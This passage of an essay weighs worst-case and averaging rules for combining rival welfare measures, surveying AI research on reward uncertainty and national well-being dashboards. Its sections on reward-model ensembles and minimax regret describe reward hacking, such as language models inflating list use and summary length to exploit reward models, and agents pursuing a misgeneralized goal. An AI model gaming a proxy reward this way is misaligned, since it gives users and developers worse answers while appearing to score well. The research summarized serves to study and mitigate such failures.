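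A change passes the unanimity rule exactly when it raises every weighted average with positive weights. A supporter of the rule can therefore accept most of Harsanyi's argument but decline to choose the weights. With (5, 5) as the baseline, the rule permits the gamble, although it forbids moving directly to either (10, 2) or (2, 10). If the result of the gamble becomes the new baseline, the rule forbids exchanging it for (4.5, 4.5), because one score would fall. The government therefore keeps the result and avoids the loss that judging options by the minimum of their expected scores can lead to.

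## What happens when learning systems optimize the worst case

Since 2017, researchers have trained agents in simple simulations, and later language models, to do well on the lowest of several scores. Such experiments can show which errors a worst-case rule guards against and how much it reduces ordinary performance. They can't show which reading of welfare is right, because the scores seldom represent theories of welfare. In many experiments, the scores come from reward functions that a system learned from the same data. These functions all estimate the same thing, so a low score may be a mistake. In others, the scores reflect the preferences of different groups of users, and a low score usually reflects what a group's members want.

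### Lava and a pot of gold

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer called Alice who programs a robot to travel to a target. Alice expects only dirt and grass on the way, so her reward function favours short routes and penalizes grass but leaves out lava. When the robot later reaches lava, it drives straight into it.

Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. Call her function w̃ and a possible true one w. The robot assumes that

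P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w)),

where V(w̃, w) is how well, judged by w, a robot that follows w̃ behaves in the training environment, and β is larger the better Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each w. Since the training environment has no lava, changing the penalty for lava doesn't change V, and Alice's function gives no evidence about that penalty. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and picks the route with the best worst-case score.

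In the experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward function literally often drove into lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it if it could tell the terrains apart. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 noisy numbers for each square. The cautious robot still did well when Alice's reward was a simple function of those numbers. When the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

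Another version resembles Armstrong's clicks and smiles. Two sensors agree about every square in training, but at test time one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

The robot did better when it took the minimum across the sampled functions at each step rather than over the whole route, because no single function then had to penalize every dangerous terrain. But the stepwise minimum is also more severe. Suppose a two-step route scores 10 and then 0 on one function, and 0 and then 10 on another. The route totals 10 on both functions, but its stepwise minimum totals 0.

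The choice of zero point also affected the results, as it does for maximin in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points and got the best results with the average features of the training environment. They suspect this one worked best because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

They acknowledge that the cautious robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". If the sampled rewards for an unfamiliar object run from −10 to 10, the worst case is −10 whether the object is lava or gold. They expected a robot would have to ask its designer about such objects.

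### Penalizing losses to others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply similar rules to an agent that shares its environment with others. The agent has a set of value functions, each of which estimates how much reward somebody could still get from a given state. When it finishes in state s′, having started in s₀, it receives its own reward plus a multiple of one of three terms:

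- the average, Σ P(V) V(s′)
- the worst case, min V(s′)
- the no-harm term, Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The no-harm term counts losses but not gains, since it caps each value at its starting level. In one grid world, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each step an agent walks lowers its reward by 1. An agent that uses the average leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any of them must make is as short as possible. If it uses the no-harm term, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer.

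With equal weights, the no-harm term is 5 for the present state and for clinics, 4.975 for schooling and 4.25 for the mood drug. It therefore gives the government no reason to build the clinics. The unanimity rule forbids schooling because it reduces pleasure, but the no-harm term only gives it a lower score, so a government with another motive for schooling might still choose it.

How much the agent gives up depends on how much weight it gives to others. In another experiment, two agents needed the same key to finish their work, and the first agent's reward included the second's multiplied by α. With α below 1/90, the first agent kept the key, and the scores were −24 for itself and −123 for the second agent. With α between 1/90 and 1, it returned the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. With α above 1, it let the second agent go first, which shifted most of the benefit to that agent and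 left the total at −58. In a different grid world, an acting agent that gave very high weight to one agent's garden gave up 50 points for a fence that forced a third agent to take a longer route.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address where realistic value functions would come from, and they note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Their method can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end.

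### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have also applied worst-case rules to language models, a much larger setting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With enough training, it produces answers that the reward model overrates, a case of Goodhart's law that researchers call overoptimization. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its original behaviour.

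Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement by supplying the training comparisons and grading the final answers. Since human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiments with a quarter of the comparisons deliberately mislabelled.

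In one set of tests, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models was used to pick the best. The models' scores were combined by averaging them, taking the minimum, or penalizing variance. All three methods improved the final grade over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with mislabelled ones. With mislabelled data, however, averaging eventually led to worse choices as the number of answers grew, while the other two methods did not.

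The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, and its final performance was noticeably worse.

Like Armstrong's exponentially weighted average, the variance penalty can lower an option's result when one of its scores rises. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for picking answers, schooling scores 7.725 − 0.5 × 2.83 = 6.31. If schooling's score for fulfilled desires rises from 9 to 10, the average rises to 7.975, but the variance grows to 3.65 and the result falls to 6.15. The rule penalizes disagreement about how good an option is, even when every score stays the same or rises. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up to the lava experiment,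 also looks for actions whose reward varies little across the sampled functions, so it can have the same problem.

### Errors that all the models share

The five reward models of Coste and colleagues differed only in their last stage of training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretrained models. On familiar data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But two reward models of the same size from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, on the two tasks tested this way, summarizing Reddit posts and answering helpfully.

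Ensembles built from different pretrained models did better than those built from one. Each ensemble selected one of 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored that selection higher than an answer from the original language model.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Average of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
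| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Helpful answers | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Helpful answers | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Helpful answers | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Using the minimum score beat using a single model in every row, but it beat the average in only one, where the reward models were smallest and probably noisiest. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several different models rather than from taking the lowest score.

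Averaging also had limits in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score for helpful answers from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used one model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when it used the average of five differently pretrained models. A more cautious rule, which subtracted the standard deviation from the average, fell more than the plain average did, from 1.70 to 0.64.

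Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the language models had learned to exploit. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly half. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. On the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A worst-case rule can reject an answer only if at least one member of the ensemble scores it low, and every member scored these answers high. No other way of combining the scores could have detected the problem either.

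They also had to fix a zero point for the reward models' scores before taking the lowest score across models. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the training data, because the data only compares answers to the same prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer that model prefers, but it can change which model gives the lowest score. So they pushed the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

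### Recent work on uncertain rewards

Later research has mostly tried to reduce the computing that ensembles need and to make their members less alike. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), some teams share most of a network among the members or train small add-ons to a common model, while others average the parameters of several reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a minimum without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains a language model directly on the comparisons, and how much training changes the probability of an answer implies a reward for that answer. The method trains several language models, shifts their implied rewards to a common zero, and uses the lowest.

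*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution p over rewards instead of one number. One way to use the distribution is to plan for a less favourable distribution q, with a penalty for how far q is from p. A standard result gives the solution:

min over q of {E_q[r] + (1/k) KL(q‖p)} = −(1/k) log E_p[exp(−k r)].

This is the soft minimum, with the probabilities in p as weights. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − kσ²/2, where k is the sharpness, so the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 0.5 corresponds to a sharpness of 1. The two differ when the distribution isn't normal, and only the variance penalty can lower the result when a score rises.

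All these methods use a limited set of learned rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow the true reward to be any function that has a given correlation r with the proxy, the reward the designers wrote down. They measure this correlation only over situations that a trusted reference policy visits. If a new policy doesn't go anywhere the reference policy never goes, it improves the true reward by at least

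r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²),

in units of the true reward's standard deviation. Here E is how many standard deviations the new policy gains on the proxy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. Suppose E = 1 and χ² = 2. With a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, so the new policy could be worse than the old one although it looks a full standard deviation better.

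In five simulated environments based on practical problems, agents trained on this worst case had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. That is partly to be expected, since they were trained for it, but they also had higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations. As with the lava robot, the guarantee covers only situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad, so Liu and colleagues' method gives an agent no reason to look for high rewards there.

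### Training for the worst-served group

A single reward model also averages over people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that, under their assumptions, such a model must serve some groups poorly. The minimum gap grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. Their alternative is to learn one reward model per group and train the language model to maximize

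min over groups of (the group's expected reward) − β × (KL penalty).

The method groups users without labels by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its users' data, and repeating. During training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest current score and updates the language model to raise that score.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, whereas the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two wishes are easy to combine, so the test was easier than one in which some users wanted short reviews and others wanted long ones.

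A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, while GPT-4 simulated users with contrasting tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, the single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's, for three pairs of groups. In rows with unequal ratios, the first group is the majority.

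| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 models. The majority did better under a single reward in only three cells, by about one point at most. But the max-min reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group gains only 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and the first group gains a point or two. The evaluation also used only 50 prompts. If each figure rests on 50 independent comparisons, its standard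 error is about 7 points, so the consistency across the three pairs is better evidence than any single cell.

### Compromises, portfolios and limits on harm

Worst-case training is still the exception. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) predicts separate scores for different aims and combines them into one number, an approach it calls practical. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that a plain sum can hide a terrible score behind several slightly good ones, and that it rewards improving a satisfactory score as much as improving an unacceptable one. The paper instead transforms each score around a minimum desirable level before adding them, and reports better results than the baselines.

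Some researchers who want to protect the lowest score still criticize maximizing it alone. *MPO* (2025), which mixes separately trained language models, finds practical limitations in both max-min training and weighted sums. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing only the lowest score often forgoes gains in the others. They use a Gini welfare function, which gives the largest weight to the lowest score, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, schooling gets 7.06, clinics 6 and the drug 5.1. All the weights are positive, so any Pareto improvement raises the total. In tests in three domains, their methods found fairer policies than existing methods did. They also show that an agent can be fairer if it acts partly at random or keeps track of how much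 each objective has already received.

With a worst-case rule or a power mean, every change of weights or sharpness normally requires retraining. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a way to avoid nearly all of this retraining by breaking the problem into a series of weighted sums and then combining models already trained for the separate objectives.

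Another response is to offer several models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) builds a small portfolio of policies for users who weight the objectives differently. In the government example, a portfolio of the drug and schooling would be enough, since no weighted average ranks the clinics first. A portfolio works for chatbots, where each user can have their own model, but not for a government that must choose one policy for everybody.

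Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the weighted sum of people's welfare as the objective but set a limit on how much any person or group can lose. They measure each person's welfare against a baseline in which the system chooses between two options at random. If each person's utility is linear in the features of the options, a single vector ψ can summarize the system's behaviour, and a vector θₙ can summarize each person's preferences. The person's welfare is then the dot product θₙ·ψ. They illustrate the approach with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

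When used to combine readings of welfare, the same method works like the unanimity rule with a tolerance for small losses. But it also selects among the permitted options using a weighted sum, which requires the readings to share a common scale.

### Rare situations and minimax regret

Some systems fail because training rarely distinguishes the intended goal from a similar one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

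Suppose that finding the cheese is worth 1 and that the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every thousand training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, and training rarely gets closer to perfection than that. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the same mouse could get nothing. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that picks the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. The adversary keeps picking mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to go where the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible result for any mix of mazes from the same set.

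A plain worst-case objective doesn't have this guarantee. If some mazes allow only a low score however well the mouse plays, the adversary can keep choosing those, and the mouse learns nothing about the others. Using regret avoids this because regret is zero in a maze where nobody could do better than the mouse.

In the grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random mazes often produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced ones did best, although they didn't always find the minimax policy. The guarantee depends on being able to train in the rare mazes and on having a correct reward there. Rival readings of welfare don't meet the second condition, since they disagree about the reward. A mouse that sees the whole maze can also do its best in every maze, so its regret can be zero everywhere, whereas none of the government's options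 has zero regret for both pleasure and objective goods.

### When a low score means danger

The experiments with ensembles suggest why taking the minimum score helps in some cases and hurts in others. If five reward models score the same answer, the effect of a mistake on the combined score depends on the kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Error in the average | Error in the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One score is 5 too high | +1 | 0 |
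| One score is 5 too low | −1 | −5 |
| All five scores are 5 too high | +5 | +5 |

The minimum is insensitive to a single overestimate but very sensitive to a single underestimate. It is also noisier than the average. If the five errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.45. The minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67, and its mean is 1.16 below the true value.

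Overestimates matter more when a system searches many answers, because it picks the ones that score highest. An underestimate usually makes it miss only one good answer among many. This probably explains some of the difference between the two ensemble studies. Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 answers, with a quarter of the training labels wrong, and using the minimum avoided a decline that occurred with the average. Eisenstein and colleagues chose from at most 64 answers, and the average usually did better.

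Estimating a low score again with new data or a differently trained model can often show whether it is noise. Averaging makes sense when the models estimate the same reading of welfare, but it hides a real conflict when they represent different readings. A system could average several estimates of each reading and take the minimum only across readings, much as MaxMin-RLHF pools the data within each group before comparing groups.

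Suppose the government has five independent estimates of each welfare score, each with a typical error of 0.3. The average of the five has a typical error of about 0.13. Schooling's loss of 0.1 in pleasure is smaller than that error and could easily be noise. The mood drug's loss of 3 points in objective goods is more than twenty times the error, so further estimates are very unlikely to remove it.

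Repeated estimates don't help if every model lacks the same information. The lava robot could retrain on Alice's maps many times and still be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar object was lava or gold. It would have to ask Alice, just as a government would need to run a small trial of an unfamiliar drug.

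## Dashboards of welfare indicators and what they can decide

A government can measure how its people are doing with many indicators, such as incomes, lifespans, murder rates and survey answers about loneliness. It can report them side by side in a dashboard or combine several into a single number, called a composite index. Like the unanimity rule, a dashboard settles a choice only if every indicator favours the same option. If the indicators disagree, the reader has to weigh them, and the dashboard doesn't show how.

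### From GDP to 31 indicators

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, has long served as a rough measure of national success. Simon Kuznets, who helped develop national accounts, warned that one can hardly infer a nation's welfare from its income. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called for official statistics to "shift emphasis from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being". Bhutan, Canada, Ecuador, Italy, New Zealand and the United Kingdom now have dashboards that cover many aspects of life.

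In 2024 the member states of the United Nations asked for a short list of indicators that every country could use alongside GDP. The secretary-general appointed a group of 14 experts, including Stiglitz, and in May 2026 the group proposed 31 indicators. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), divides them into four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
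|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles: peace, human rights, respect for the planet | 5 | deaths in conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, air quality |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | wealth share of the richest 1%, poverty rate, overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

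Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect them. The list isn't based on a single theory of welfare. It includes life satisfaction, as well as loneliness, which is a measure of how people feel, but most of the other indicators of current well-being would fit an objective-list theory. None of them directly measures whether people get what they want.

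The main reason for reporting the indicators separately is that a total can hide a loss. In Eastern Africa, for example, yearly GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 while an index of biodiversity intactness fell from 73% to 68%. The group warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which a country's total wealth grows because new roads and factories outweigh the forests it has lost. A ministry can also use separate figures to see where to act. The group wants qualitative monitoring of human rights as well, because it says torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics.

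### The case for a headline number

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP doesn't think a dashboard is enough. When one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall, or by how much. GDP is narrow, but it is a single figure that is easy to compare across countries and years. It also comes out every quarter, whereas several of the proposed indicators appear two to four years late. Participants in the group's consultations warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default.

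The group therefore recommends developing a few headline indicators to go with the dashboard, but its members couldn't agree on any. They describe two possibilities. The first adjusts household income per person up or down according to how a country's inequality compares with a fixed global reference level. The second makes the same adjustment, then deducts for shortfalls from a benchmark in health, environmental quality or other dimensions. Suppose a country has an average income of $30,000, and the second indicator reduces this by 10% for high inequality and then by 20% for poor health. Its headline figure would be 30,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = $21,600. If deductions apply only below the benchmark, further gains in health don't raise the figure of a country that has already reached it.

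Somebody has to decide how large the deductions should be. The report's box on aggregate indices compares several ways of setting weights. Statistical methods such as principal component analysis derive them from patterns in the data, which hides the value judgements. Two indicators may move together without either mattering much to anyone. Equal weights are transparent but arbitrary. Expert panels and public consultations make the judgements explicit, but the results depend on how the organizers frame the questions and whose views they hear.

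The remaining approach uses people's own preferences. Researchers can ask people which trade-offs they would make, observe their choices, or estimate how strongly each indicator predicts life satisfaction and use the estimates as weights. The last method is convenient but not neutral between readings of welfare. If knowledge is good for people whether or not it makes them more satisfied, weights based on life satisfaction will undervalue it.

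Governments are also divided over whether to have a headline number. According to the United Nations (2026), a September paper summarizing more than 160 submissions found that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already use such measures. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 proposed indicators, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own.

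### What separate averages leave out

A dashboard of national averages can also omit information that no choice of weights would restore. Decancq (2015), in *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality in the OECD Member Countries*, gives an example with two countries of three people each and two dimensions, here called health and income.

| Person | Country A, health | Country A, income | Country B, health | Country B, income |
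|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Average health is 0.33 in both countries, and so is average income. Inequality in each dimension is also the same, so the two dashboards look identical. But in country B the same person is worst off in both dimensions. If we average each person's two scores, the people in country A get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and those in country B get 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

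Decancq therefore recommends combining the dimensions for each person first and only then combining the people. Many composite indices combine the people first, which loses the information about who has what. But the order of steps doesn't settle which country is better. Suppose income is of little use to people too ill to enjoy it, so that each person's welfare is the lower of their two scores. Welfare is then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the people of country A, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for those of country B, so B is at least as good for everyone.

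Combining the dimensions for each person requires data on every dimension from the same people. When Decancq wrote, no such data set covered every OECD member, so the paper used a synthetic one built from national figures and a worldwide survey. The UN proposal partly addresses the problem by including a multidimensional poverty index, which measures how far deprivations overlap.

### The trade-offs inside an index

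The best-known composite index of welfare is the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income, with equal weights. Any such index implies a rate at which income makes up for a shorter life. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, put the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and only $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The values differ because the index uses the logarithm of income, so the same sum raises a poor country's score by much more than a rich country's. Decancq and Lugo also note that the programme denied in its 2005 report that gains in income or education could compensate for losses in life expectancy, although its index allowed this.

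The index was an arithmetic average until 2010, when the programme replaced it with a geometric mean, which makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one. The trade-offs didn't go away. In recent versions of the index, the health score is zero at a life expectancy of 20 years, and the income score is zero at $100 per person. If L is life expectancy and y is income, the index rises and falls with the product

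(L − 20) × (education score) × log(y/100).

An extra year of life raises the first factor by a fraction 1/(L − 20). A small sum d of extra income raises the last factor by a fraction d/(y log(y/100)). The two have the same effect on the index when

d = y log(y/100) / (L − 20).

In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 55, a year of life is therefore worth about $66. At $50,000 and 80 years, it is worth about $5,180. An arithmetic average with the same scales, which reach their maximum at 85 years and $75,000, would give about $102 and $5,090. The geometric mean lowers the value of a year in the poor country because it gives extra weight to the lowest score, and that country scores lower on income than on health. If the poor country's government wanted to raise its index, it could accept a one-year fall in life expectancy in return for about 7% more income.

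Decancq cites papers from 1997 and 2012 in which the economist Martin Ravallion criticized the trade-offs implicit in the index. The calculation shows why those trade-offs are hard to defend. A cautious formula protects whichever score is lowest on the chosen scales, which may not be what people most want to protect.

The OECD took a different approach in 2011 with its Better Life Index, which covers 11 dimensions of life, from housing to work-life balance. A website lets users weight each dimension and ranks countries by those weights, so the OECD doesn't have to impose its own. But each user's weights still apply to everyone in every country. Decancq notes that one can call this paternalistic, since it uses one observer's priorities to judge how well other people's lives are going.

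Decancq and Lugo also discuss "most favourable" weighting, which assesses each country using the weights that suit it best. Without limits on the weights, all the weight goes to the highest score, which is the reverse of maximin. Under this rule, the government in our example would choose the mood drug, which scores 10 for pleasure.

### How often the weights change a ranking

If two countries keep the same order whatever the weights, we can rank them without agreeing on the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, counted how often this happens. A country ranks at least as high as another under every set of weights exactly when it scores at least as high on every indicator, because all the weight could be on any one indicator.

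The Human Development Index for 2004 covered 177 countries, which form 15,576 pairs. In 10,875 of these pairs, or 69.8%, the two countries kept the same order whatever weights the index's components had. The share was far lower for some other indices.

| Index | Variables | Pairs that keep their order under all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% |
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
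| Environmental Performance Index, two broad groups | 2 | 47.4% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% |
| Environmental Performance Index, six groups | 6 | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, ten groups | 10 | 1.5% |

These differences depend on how often the variables disagree, not on how many there are. Foster and colleagues show that adding copies of a variable changes nothing if the copies share its weight. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two indicators. It is the share of country pairs they rank the same way minus the share they rank opposite ways. In 2004, health and income had the highest tau, at 0.66, followed by education and income at 0.58 and health and education at 0.55.

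With three indicators and no ties, these figures determine the result. For any pair of countries, count +1 for every two indicators that agree and −1 for every two that disagree. The total is 3 if all three agree and otherwise −1, since two of them must then agree with each other and disagree with the third. If all three agree for a share p of the pairs, the average total is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. The average total is also the sum of the three taus, so

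p = (1 + 0.55 + 0.66 + 0.58) / 4 ≈ 0.70,

which matches the count. Three unrelated indicators would agree on only a quarter of the pairs.

The rows for the Environmental Performance Index all use the same underlying data. Merging ten groups into two raised the share of settled comparisons from 1.5% to 47.4%, because averaging within each merged group hides some disagreement. A dashboard can therefore look more decisive because someone has already weighted some of its indicators against each other. The UN's 31 indicators would agree more often if statisticians first combined them into four component scores, but they would have to choose weights within each component.

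The high share for human development is also less useful than it looks, because many of the pairs compare a rich country with a poor one, and most people could rank those without an index. Among the top ten countries in the 2004 ranking, only 4 of the 45 pairs kept their order under all weights. Most policy choices are more like these close comparisons than comparisons between rich and poor countries.

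### Between unanimity and a fixed set of weights

Foster and colleagues also measure how much the weights can change before a ranking reverses. In 2004 Ireland led Canada by 0.006 overall but trailed it by 0.037 on health, so giving health enough extra weight would reverse their order. Australia also led Sweden by 0.006, but it scored higher on all three indicators, so no change of weights could reverse that order.

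Let A be the leading country's overall advantage at the starting weights, and let B be its largest disadvantage on any one indicator. Suppose we allow a share ε of the total weight to move to any indicator, while the rest stays as it was. The leader's advantage is then at least (1 − ε)A − εB, which stays at or above zero as long as

ε ≤ A / (A + B).

This limit is 100% for Australia and Sweden but only 0.006/(0.006 + 0.037), or about 14%, for Ireland and Canada. In a later version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) report that about 92% of all country pairs have a limit of at least 25%. With three indicators, moving 25% of the weight lets each indicator's weight range from 25% to 50%. The method also works for the current index, which is a geometric mean, because its logarithm is an ordinary average of the indicators' logarithms.

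The same measure applies to the government's options, starting from equal weights on the four readings of welfare.

| Ranking | Lead on average | Largest disadvantage | Weight that can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics above present state | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Schooling above present state | 2.725 | 0.1 | 96% |
| Schooling above clinics | 1.725 | 1.1 | 61% |
| Mood drug above present state | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
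| Schooling above mood drug | 1.225 | 5.1 | 19% |
| Mood drug above clinics | 0.5 | 4 | 11% |

The unanimity rule forbids both schooling and the drug, but one would have to be almost certain that welfare is only pleasure to rank schooling below the present state. A much smaller shift of weight towards objective goods is enough to defeat the case for the drug. I think a dashboard would be much more useful with a table like this beside it. However, as with any weighted average, the percentages depend on the units of the scores, except for the figure of 100%.

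### Scoring AI systems on human flourishing

Developers of AI tests have also had to choose between a dashboard and a total. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions about seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. A language model gets three scores on each dimension. The first is the share of factual questions it answers correctly. The second is a grade that other language models give its advice on that dimension. The third is a grade for how well its advice about other matters serves the dimension, so an answer about retirement savings can earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family.

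The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three scores within each dimension, then of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that a strong result in one area can't mask a weak one elsewhere. Of the 28 models they tested, OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, although it scored only 43 on faith.

The ordinary average of o3's seven scores would be 73, less than two points above the geometric mean. The gap is larger when the scores are further apart. On character, o3-mini scored 11 for factual questions, 86 for its advice and 85 for its advice on other matters. The geometric mean of these scores is 43, while their average is 61. The factual questions all came from one existing test of moral scenarios, so a quirk in that test could have lowered the whole character score.

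Other rules would have changed the ranking. If we judge each model by its lowest score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from joint seventh place to second, with 42 for faith. The dashboard settles some comparisons without any rule. For example, o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second overall, on all seven dimensions. But o3 didn't beat Grok 3 on all of them, because Grok 3 scored 70 on happiness and o3 scored 68.

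Every model scored lowest on faith. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate dimension to a framework they adapted from a Harvard research programme, which treats religious community as a route to flourishing and not as a part of it. Without faith, o3's total would be 78. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (December 2025), an update, kept the geometric mean but used 807 questions. All these scores measure the quality of a model's answers, not whether the people who receive them go on to live better lives.

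### Sen's intersection approach

Economists and philosophers also want to know which of two people is worse off, because many theories of justice give priority to the worst off. John Rawls proposed comparing people by their "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income. This comparison again requires weights, since one person may have more income and another more opportunities.

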